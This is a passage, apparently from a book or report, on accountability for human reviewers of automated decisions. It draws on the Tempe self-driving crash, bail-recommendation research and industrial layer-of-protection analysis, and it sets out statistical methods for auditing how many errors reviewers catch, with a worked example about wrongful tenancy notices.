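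They also group the causes of failure into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. An inquiry that stops at "human error" examines only one of these categories. They find failures in all five in Tempe.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction, because each question the machine asks shows the person something about how it is reaching its result. But they accept that this involves an unavoidable trade-off between explainability and legal responsibility. If a housing officer answers 20 questions while the software works through a case, she can explain the result better, but it is harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. If she only approves the finished decision, her role is clear, but perhaps nobody knows how the software reached that decision.

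"Unavoidable" is probably too strong. If the city keeps the software and the officer's answers, an investigator can often rerun the case with one answer changed and see whether the result changes. This won't settle every case, since a mistake may depend on several answers together. The clear attribution in the simpler arrangement can also be misleading. An approval shows who signed but not how much influence she had, and a moral crumple zone forms when people treat the two as the same.

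When nobody can separate the causes of a harm, Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British lawsuits over mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some victims had worked for several negligent employers and couldn't prove whose asbestos had made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover full damages from any one of them. Proportional liability would raise the same difficulty in AI cases, since a tenant would go without 30 per cent of a large claim if a court assigned that share to a housing officer who couldn't pay it.

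### What blame does to decisions

When people expect blame, they change their decisions to avoid it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found signs of this among bail judges in Kentucky. An algorithm there rated defendants' risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The risk calculation stayed the same, and judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

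The change let Albright test two theories of why recommendations influence judges. Judges could already see the risk ratings, so if recommendations matter only because they convey information, the new recommendation should have had no effect. If they also protect judges from blame, lenient bail should have become more common, because judges could now point to the legislature's advice if a defendant they released committed a crime.

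| Defendants | Given lenient bail without the recommendation | Estimated increase |
|---|---:|---:|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | about 15 points |
| Close to the high-risk cut-off | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 points |
| Minor charge and no risk factors | 66% | about 15 points |

The first figure is probably too high, because the law also made judges consider the risk rating, which had been optional. Albright estimates that they were already using it in about 80 per cent of cases. The second row, which allows for this, amounts to a 30 to 40 per cent rise in lenient decisions for marginal cases. The third row is a useful check, since judges could see without an algorithm that these defendants were low risk.

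Albright didn't measure judges' fear of blame, so the explanation is an inference. Judges may also have respected the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Protection from blame can also be useful. A judge who is criticised for releasing the wrong person, but never for detaining someone harmless, has a reason to be too strict, and a recommendation may correct for that.

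The same incentives affect anyone who reviews a system's output. Let *p* again be the chance that the system is wrong about a case. Let *G* be the blame a reviewer expects for going along with a wrong output, and *D* the blame for departing from a correct one. She protects herself best by using the threshold from triage with blame in place of harm, and overriding only when

*p* > *D* / (*G* + *D*)

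If both mistakes do equal harm, she should override whenever the system is more likely wrong than right. But if a mistake she makes alone brings four times as much blame as one she shares with the system, she will wait until she is 80 per cent sure the system is wrong. In a moral crumple zone, where she carries the blame for every error she approves, the ratio may be reversed. She would then override when she is only 20 per cent sure, and most of her overrides could be false. Htin describes social workers who face both dangers. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override a risk score and a child dies, and for the bias if they follow a biased score.

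Experiments suggest that following a system's advice only partly protects a person from liability. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. People held the doctor less liable for accepting an AI system's advice to give the standard treatment than for rejecting it, but rejecting advice to give an unusual treatment offered no similar protection.

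Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied how people assign blame when a human and an automated system share control of a car. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, they found that if only one made a mistake, people blamed that one, but if both did, people blamed the human more. Both made mistakes in the Tempe case. Participants read short invented stories, without investigators' findings or lawyers' arguments, so the results are better evidence of first reactions than of court verdicts. However, Elish thinks first reactions are what create moral crumple zones.

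Reviewers may also blame themselves. Many of the analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' study regarded the final recommendation as their own. If it had gone badly wrong, they would probably have accepted responsibility without mentioning the AI agent that had influenced them.

### The case for a named person

Reviewers should sometimes be liable. The Tempe operator, for example, could have put her phone away. If reviewers face no consequences for ignoring their work, some will ignore it, and the people who depend on them will be less safe. Chiodo and colleagues warn against making operators into scapegoats, but they make an exception for those who are malicious or seriously negligent.

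A named person also gives victims somebody to question, which matters when two organisations can each blame the other, as in the SCHUFA case. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because society can't hold machines accountable in a way that serves justice. But a victim who has heard from the officer who signed the letter may stop asking questions and never learn about the daily target.

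An American aviation rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. Elish cites this rule as an example of responsibility that hasn't kept up with the automation of control. But the rule does pair responsibility with authority, since a pilot who thinks a plane is unsafe can refuse to take off. Many reviewers of automated decisions have no comparable authority.

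Blaming the operator also doesn't have to mean excusing the company. Htin uses a well-known test from American negligence law, under which someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. For the operator, the precaution was watching the road instead of a television show, a burden of little more than boredom. Uber's precautions included checking its own camera footage and keeping the second operator. These were a greater burden, but they would have protected people from every distracted operator in the fleet. Both Uber and the operator could fail the test, and finding one negligent doesn't reduce the other's fault.

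Htin also explains when the test doesn't work for reviewers. If a hospital buys an AI tool because it finds patterns no doctor can see, a doctor has no reasonable way to check those findings. Punishing her for missing an error wouldn't make her or anyone else more careful, because there was nothing more she could have done.

### Matching liability to information, time and power

Both sides can therefore agree that a person should be liable for a failure to the extent that she had the information to recognise it, the time to act and the power to change the result. This protects people who had no real chance to prevent the harm, as critics of scapegoating want, and defenders of personal responsibility give up little because threats can't deter someone who couldn't have acted differently. The condition applies to organisations too.

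| | Operator in Tempe | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A clear view of the road, but no useful alert | Knowledge of the software's design; footage of its operators; 18 known breaches of the phone rule |
| Time | Several seconds, if she was watching | About five months after the change to one operator |
| Power | To brake or steer | To add alerts, restore the second operator or stop the tests |

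On this view, the operator was liable for not watching, but Uber was also liable because it made it likely that nobody would be watching and removed the safeguards that would have helped. The criminal case dealt only with the operator's liability.

An organisation's documents often show whether liability matches control. In a contract, the important clauses cover who pays when the system is wrong and who may see its records. If the city's supplier calls the system's output "advisory", makes the city responsible for every decision and keeps the system's error rates confidential, the officer is held responsible for mistakes she has no way to anticipate. The city could insist on seeing the error rates and promise to cover her legal costs unless she was seriously negligent.

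A reviewer's job description should state her caseload, the time for each case and her power to refuse, as well as her duties. Anyone assessing the role should compare the description with the logs. An officer who must "consider all relevant evidence" in 150 cases a day has a duty she can't perform, much like Cigna's doctors.

New paperwork can also increase a reviewer's liability without helping her. At the time of the crash, Uber's phone rule was in a policy booklet, and employees didn't sign it separately. Afterwards, Uber had them acknowledge it as a separate document. This makes the rule clearer but gives the company better evidence against the next operator who breaks it. Uber's other changes did more for safety. It put a second person back in the car, turned Volvo's emergency braking back on and installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

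The recommendations in an incident report often reveal more than the stated cause. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Tempe crash but addressed all six recommendations to organisations: two to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle regulators and one to Uber. A city can check its own reports in the same way. If ten in a row recommend retraining the officer and none recommends changing her caseload or the software, the city is probably using the post to absorb blame.

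## Auditing whether the role works as a safety control

An auditor has to find out how many errors a review role stops, taking into account errors nobody has noticed, whereas an accident inquiry starts from one failure. Even a reviewer with enough information, time and power to be fairly held liable may stop very few errors. The auditor won't find a figure in published research. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which looks at software developers who supervise AI agents, describes most work on oversight as conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. *Human oversight done right*, a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, proposed testing, in every high-risk use of AI, whether oversight prevents harm. An organisation can run such a test on its own review roles.

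### The audit in five steps

1. State the failure the role should stop. "Unfair decisions" is too vague to count. "The city cuts the benefit of a tenant who lives alone" is specific enough, because someone can establish whether it happened. Gaube and colleagues list three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and doing better together than either person or system would alone. The auditor needs to know which aim the organisation is claiming.
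2. Check that the reviewer could see the failure, had time to deal with it and could act. The auditor takes a few known errors and reconstructs what was on the reviewer's screen. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves an AI agent's general plan and therefore can't catch a mistake in the details of one command. If the telling fact was missing in most of the known errors, the organisation should fix that before paying for further measurement.
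3. Measure the catch rate and the false overrides on the same set of cases. Someone independent has to establish the right answers, including in a random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends sampling agreements to detect rubber-stamping.
4. Make the no-reviewer comparison, which is an estimate of what would have happened if the role had not existed.
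5. Trace what changed after each override. The auditor follows the correction to the bank account, the letter or the locked door, and checks whether anyone corrected the software too.

The fifth step often lowers the result of the third. Suppose an officer notices 80 per cent of errors, makes the right decision in 90 per cent of those, and gets 70 per cent of her corrections into the payment system in time. She stops about half of the errors (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7), but an auditor who counted only her decisions would report 72 per cent.

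### Estimating what would have happened without the reviewer

It is easiest for the auditor to start with the system's original output, if the organisation saved it before anyone could change it. The auditor counts the harm this output would have caused and subtracts the harm that remained after review.

Counting the errors a reviewer catches overstates the benefit when someone else would have caught the same errors. If a clerk stops 20 wrong payments in a year, but the bank would have rejected 12 of them because the accounts were closed, the clerk prevented eight. Review may also change how other people work. If the staff who enter the invoices take less care because they know the clerk will check, some of the errors the clerk catches would not have happened without the review.

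The best evidence of whether review reduces harm comes from skipping it in a random selection of cases and comparing their outcomes with those of reviewed cases. A city could do this with small payments it can easily recover, but not with evictions. It could instead introduce the role for evictions in different districts at different times, in random order. ExpertTest can show that reviewers have information the software lacks, but not whether their decisions reduce harm.

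### How engineers credit an operator

Chemical engineers have long had to decide how far to rely on a person who responds to an alarm. In layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), they estimate how often something will start to go wrong, then multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose a filling error would make a petrol tank overflow once every ten years if nothing stopped it. An operator who responds to an alarm fails one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in 100. The expected number of overflows per year is

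0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one every 10,000 years. The engineers have given the operator "credit" for reducing the risk tenfold. If the operator really fails half the time, overflows are five times as likely, and the plant could run for decades without anyone finding out.

Engineers therefore attach conditions to the credit, which Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group set out in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), after petrol from an overflowing tank caused an explosion at the Buncefield depot in 2005. The operator's response must be independent of whatever caused the problem. An alarm that relies on the tank's gauge earns no credit against a failure of that gauge. At Buncefield, the gauge stuck and its alarms stayed silent. The alarm must also be clear and must not get lost among other alarms. The operator needs enough time to notice it, work out the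 cause, plan a response and carry it out before the accident becomes unavoidable. Written instructions should cover the response, operators should practise it, and someone must always be there to carry it out.

Even when a plant meets all these conditions, the Group allows it to claim a failure probability no lower than 0.1 for an ordinary alarm and operator. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, put the best achievable figure at about 0.05 and say engineers would normally round it up to 0.1. A plant that wants to claim a lower probability needs a specialist analysis.

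Bridges and Clark prefer evidence from drills to justify the one-in-ten figure, and reject some companies' view that a written procedure and a training course are enough. In their example, 20 operators each practise 130 alarm responses once a year, for a total of 2,600 drills. At ten minutes per drill, each operator spends about 22 hours a year practising. American regulators already require nuclear plant operators to take yearly tests on abnormal events.

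*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives a formula for estimating an operator's chance of failure. An operator who practises a response once a year starts with about a 2 per cent chance. High stress doubles that, and having no standard rules for spoken instructions triples it. The result, about 13 per cent, is above the one-in-ten limit, so the operator earns no credit as a safety control.

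If one member of a work group makes a mistake, Bridges and Clark normally give no credit for checks by anyone else in the group, including the supervisor, because people who work together come to trust each other. The Leadership Group's test is to ask why the checker would spot an error that the first person missed. Without a good answer, the plant should claim no credit for the check. For example, a checker may confirm that a valve is closed but rely on a colleague to say which valve it should be. A city that counts a housing officer and her manager as two safeguards would often fail this test.

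### Where the comparison with judgement breaks down

When a tank alarm alerts an operator to a problem, plant staff have usually worked out the right response in advance. No alarm alerts a housing panel when software miscounts a tenant's brother. The panel has to discover the problem, establish the facts and perhaps decide what the rule means. The nearest industrial equivalent is an operator who has to diagnose a novel fault. Bridges and colleagues give such operators no credit in LOPA because, although they can be useful, nobody can state in advance how often they will succeed.

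LOPA also counts only failures to act, not unnecessary actions. An operator who shuts down a pump unnecessarily costs the company money but usually leaves the plant safe. A reviewer who wrongly overrides a decision may hurt someone as badly as a wrong decision by the software would have, so the audit has to count false overrides as well as misses.

The one-in-ten figure shouldn't be applied to review roles. The testers who approved Claude Code's commands missed more than eight in ten of the dangerous ones. But an organisation should adopt the same burden of proof and assume that a reviewer doesn't reduce risk until it has evidence that she does. Her approval shouldn't be a reason to relax any other safeguard.

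### What the usual measures can show

Most organisations already record how often reviewers override the system. In an invented example, three offices each handle 1,000 cases and override the system in 2 per cent of them.

| | System errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs changed | Errors left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good system, alert reviewer | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
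| Very good system, overactive reviewer | 5 | 1 | 19 | 23 |

The first reviewer removes most of the errors, the second doesn't change the total, and the third more than quadruples it. A low override rate can mean that the system is good or that the reviewer is absent. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high rate doesn't show good oversight either, and recommends reading a selection of cases alongside the figures.

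*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, suggests comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate, and concludes that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This test works well for a clerk who handles 10,000 payments a month, but it can wrongly fail a panel that hears 40 cases a year. If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the panel catches 60 per cent of those errors, with no false overrides, the panel has a 30 per cent chance of going a whole year without an override.

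For a panel as for a payment clerk, time per case can rule out a proper review but can't confirm one.

When nearly every case ends the same way, reviewers can agree often even if they review carelessly. Two reviewers who each object to a random 5 per cent of cases, without reading any, will agree about 90 per cent of the time. The auditor should check how often reviewers object to the same cases. Reviewers who do so may still share a mistake because they read the same summary.

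Reversals on appeal cover only the decisions that someone contested, as in the insurance cases. A tenant who wrongly keeps her benefit won't appeal. Other tenants don't know how to appeal, or fear that complaining will make things worse, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out. If the number of reversals falls, the panel may have improved or tenants may have given up on appealing.

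### Too few cases to judge anyone

A panel that makes 40 rulings a year, using software that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, will face about two errors a year on average, and none in about one year out of eight. If there are two, an excellent panel that catches 90 per cent of errors has an 81 per cent chance of catching both, while a mediocre one that catches half has a 25 per cent chance. A manager who praised or dismissed people based on one year's results would therefore be responding mostly to luck.

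Seeded cases, which contain errors the auditor has planted, provide more chances to measure the catch rate. If the reviewer catches all of them, the auditor can rule out a true miss rate of *m* or higher, with 95 per cent confidence, once the number of seeded errors *n* is large enough that

(1 − *m*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To show with 95 per cent confidence that their miss rate is below 10 per cent, a reviewer has to catch all the errors in a test containing at least 29. A reviewer who misses 10 per cent of errors would have a 0.047 probability of catching all 29 by chance. With 28 errors, that probability would still be above 0.05.

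| Miss rate to rule out | Seeded errors needed if the reviewer catches all | Needed if she misses one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 6 | 10 |
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |

Even a very good reviewer who catches 95 per cent of errors has only a 23 per cent chance of passing this test by catching 29 in a row. A failure means the auditor lacks proof of a low miss rate, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer is bad. It is better to decide beforehand how many misses to allow and to plant enough cases for that allowance.

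Planting 29 errors among the clerk's 10,000 monthly payments barely changes the work, but adding 29 to the panel's 40 annual rulings would make 31 of 69 cases wrong, counting the 2 real errors. People find more errors when errors are common, so the panel would do better in the test than in an ordinary year. To keep the share of errors at 5 per cent, the auditor would have to invent 580 extra cases, 551 of them with nothing wrong. A panel with so few cases can't be given enough secret tests to measure it well, so the auditor needs other evidence.

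### Replays, pooling and second readers

Past cases with known outcomes are more realistic than invented ones. The auditor removes the outcome, changes the names and gives the files to reviewers who haven't seen them. The panel could review 30 in a few days set aside for it. Because the members would know it was a test, the result is best treated as an upper limit on their everyday performance. The radiologists in the mammogram study, for instance, found more cancers in the laboratory than their practice did in everyday work. Old files also test reviewers only on errors that somebody eventually found, which may have been the easier ones.

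Several cities can pool their results. Bridges and colleagues report 98 alarm drills at three chemical companies, covering 12 different responses, without one failure. No response had more than 12 drills. Four of the alarms had only five drills each, and five successes out of five rule out only a failure rate above 45 per cent. The 98 drills pooled rule out a rate above 3 per cent. The companies think pooling is reasonable because the tasks are so similar.

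These drills also didn't measure whether operators would notice the alarm, because the tester handed each operator a card describing it. The paper recommends doubling the observed failure rate to allow for the stress of a real emergency, but the observed rate was zero, so doubling it has no effect. Doubling the upper limit, to 6 per cent, would be more cautious.

Pooling results from several cities can hide poor performance in one of them. If ten cities face the same number of errors, and nine catch 90 per cent of theirs while the tenth catches none, the average is still 81 per cent. The auditor should at least check that the cities use the same software, rules and working methods, and look for any city whose results are far from the others.

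A blind second review uses real cases and needs no planted errors. A second reviewer decides a random sample of cases without seeing the first reviewer's rulings, and someone independent investigates each disagreement. The overlap between the errors they find gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 real errors, the second finds 10, and 8 are the same. The second reviewer found two thirds of the first reviewer's errors. If the 10 errors she found are also two thirds of the total, there were 15. Together the reviewers found 14 different errors, so they probably both missed one. This estimate assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If both tend to miss the same difficult errors, the true number is higher.

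### When reviewers recognise the test

Reviewers may recognize a planted case because its documents are unusually tidy, all bear the same date, or concern a tenant with no earlier correspondence. If they do, they will take more care over it than over real cases, and the measured catch rate will be too high.

The auditor can check whether reviewers recognized the seeded tests by asking them afterwards which cases they thought were tests. If they guess no better than chance, the disguise probably worked. If they guess well, the auditor can compare their catch rates on suspected and unsuspected tests to see how much the result depends on recognition. Some seeded cases should contain no error, so that spotting a test doesn't also reveal the answer. Keeping individual results from the people who decide pay also helps, because reviewers who fear for their jobs have a strong reason to look for tests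 and warn each other.

Someone outside the review team has to know which cases are planted as tests and stop them from having real effects. Otherwise, a duty officer who correctly handles a planted threat could send the police to a stranger's door.

### A worked audit of notices to quit

Suppose five cities use the same software to find abandoned council flats from electricity use, returned post and building entry records. When it identifies a flat as abandoned, it recommends ending the tenancy. In each city, an officer reviews about 40 recommendations a year and has 90 minutes for each. The cities describe these officers as a safeguard against wrongful eviction. An auditor examines three years of records from all five cities, covering 600 recommendations.

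She defines the failure as serving notice on a tenant who still lives in the flat but has, for example, spent two months in hospital. The officers have enough time and can phone the tenant for more information, but many files contain no working number. They can also refuse a recommendation, but the software sends notices at six each evening, and a refusal entered after that doesn't stop the notice.

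The officers refused 36 recommendations and approved 564. The auditor investigates all the refusals and a random third of the approvals, 188 cases. She finds that 18 refusals were right and the other 18 were false overrides, because in those cases the tenant had left. Four of the 188 approvals were wrong, which suggests about 12 among all 564. The software therefore made about 30 errors in 600 recommendations, a base rate of 5 per cent. The officers caught 18 of them, or 60 per cent, and overturned 18 of about 570 correct recommendations, or 3 per cent. Because the estimate of missed errors rests on only four cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 78 per cent.

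To find out why officers miss errors, she gives each of the five officers six old files with known errors, mixed with files that have none. Half of the files with errors include a working phone number, and an actor playing the tenant answers the calls. The officers catch 14 of 15 errors when they can reach the tenant and seven of 15 when they can't. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance.

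Officers correctly refused 18 of the 30 wrongful notices, but stopped only 14. When the auditor traces the refusals, she finds that officers entered four of them after six o'clock, and those notices went out anyway. As a result, 16 tenants received a wrongful notice, not the 12 on record.

To compare outcomes with and without a reviewer, she also has to consider what those tenants would have done for themselves. In records from before the role existed, nine out of ten wrongly served tenants with a working phone number got the notice withdrawn without help. Only half of those without one did, and the rest lost their homes. She applies those rates to her estimates.

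| | Working number | No working number | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software errors | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Notices stopped in time | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Homes lost without officers | 1.6 | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Homes lost with officers | 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

The officers made 18 correct refusals in three years but saved only about three homes, because most of the people they helped could have helped themselves. Their work took 900 hours. They also made 18 false overrides, each of which kept an abandoned flat empty for about four months longer, a total of six years of lost housing.

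The auditor can give one of four verdicts. She could tell the cities to keep the role as it is, but the role does least for the tenants most likely to lose their homes. She could recommend replacing it with an automated check. A text message asking "Do you still live here?" would probably reach most of the tenants whom officers now phone, but not a hospital patient whose phone is switched off. She could recommend changing the role so that it does protect tenants. If no practical change would achieve that, the cities might still want an official to consider each case before anyone loses a home, and they could keep the role for that reason as long as they said so and stopped listing it as a protection against wrongful eviction.

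The auditor recommends redesigning the role. The software should send the text message first. If nobody replies, the officer should visit the flat, speak to the neighbours and contact the next of kin. No notice should go out until the officer releases it. Over three years there might be 450 visits, or 30 a year in each city. If the new process stops 13 of the 16 errors involving tenants with a working number and 11 of the other 14, it will save about seven homes instead of three. The figure for visits is a guess, so the auditor sets a test for it in advance.

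In the next year, there should be about 200 recommendations and ten errors across the five cities. The auditor will investigate every case and accept the redesign if officers stop at least eight of the ten errors in time. Under the old process, they would stop that many less than 4 per cent of the time. A new process that stops 80 per cent of errors on average would still fail this test about one time in three, so if the redesign fails, she will need a second year of cases before she can conclude that it doesn't work.
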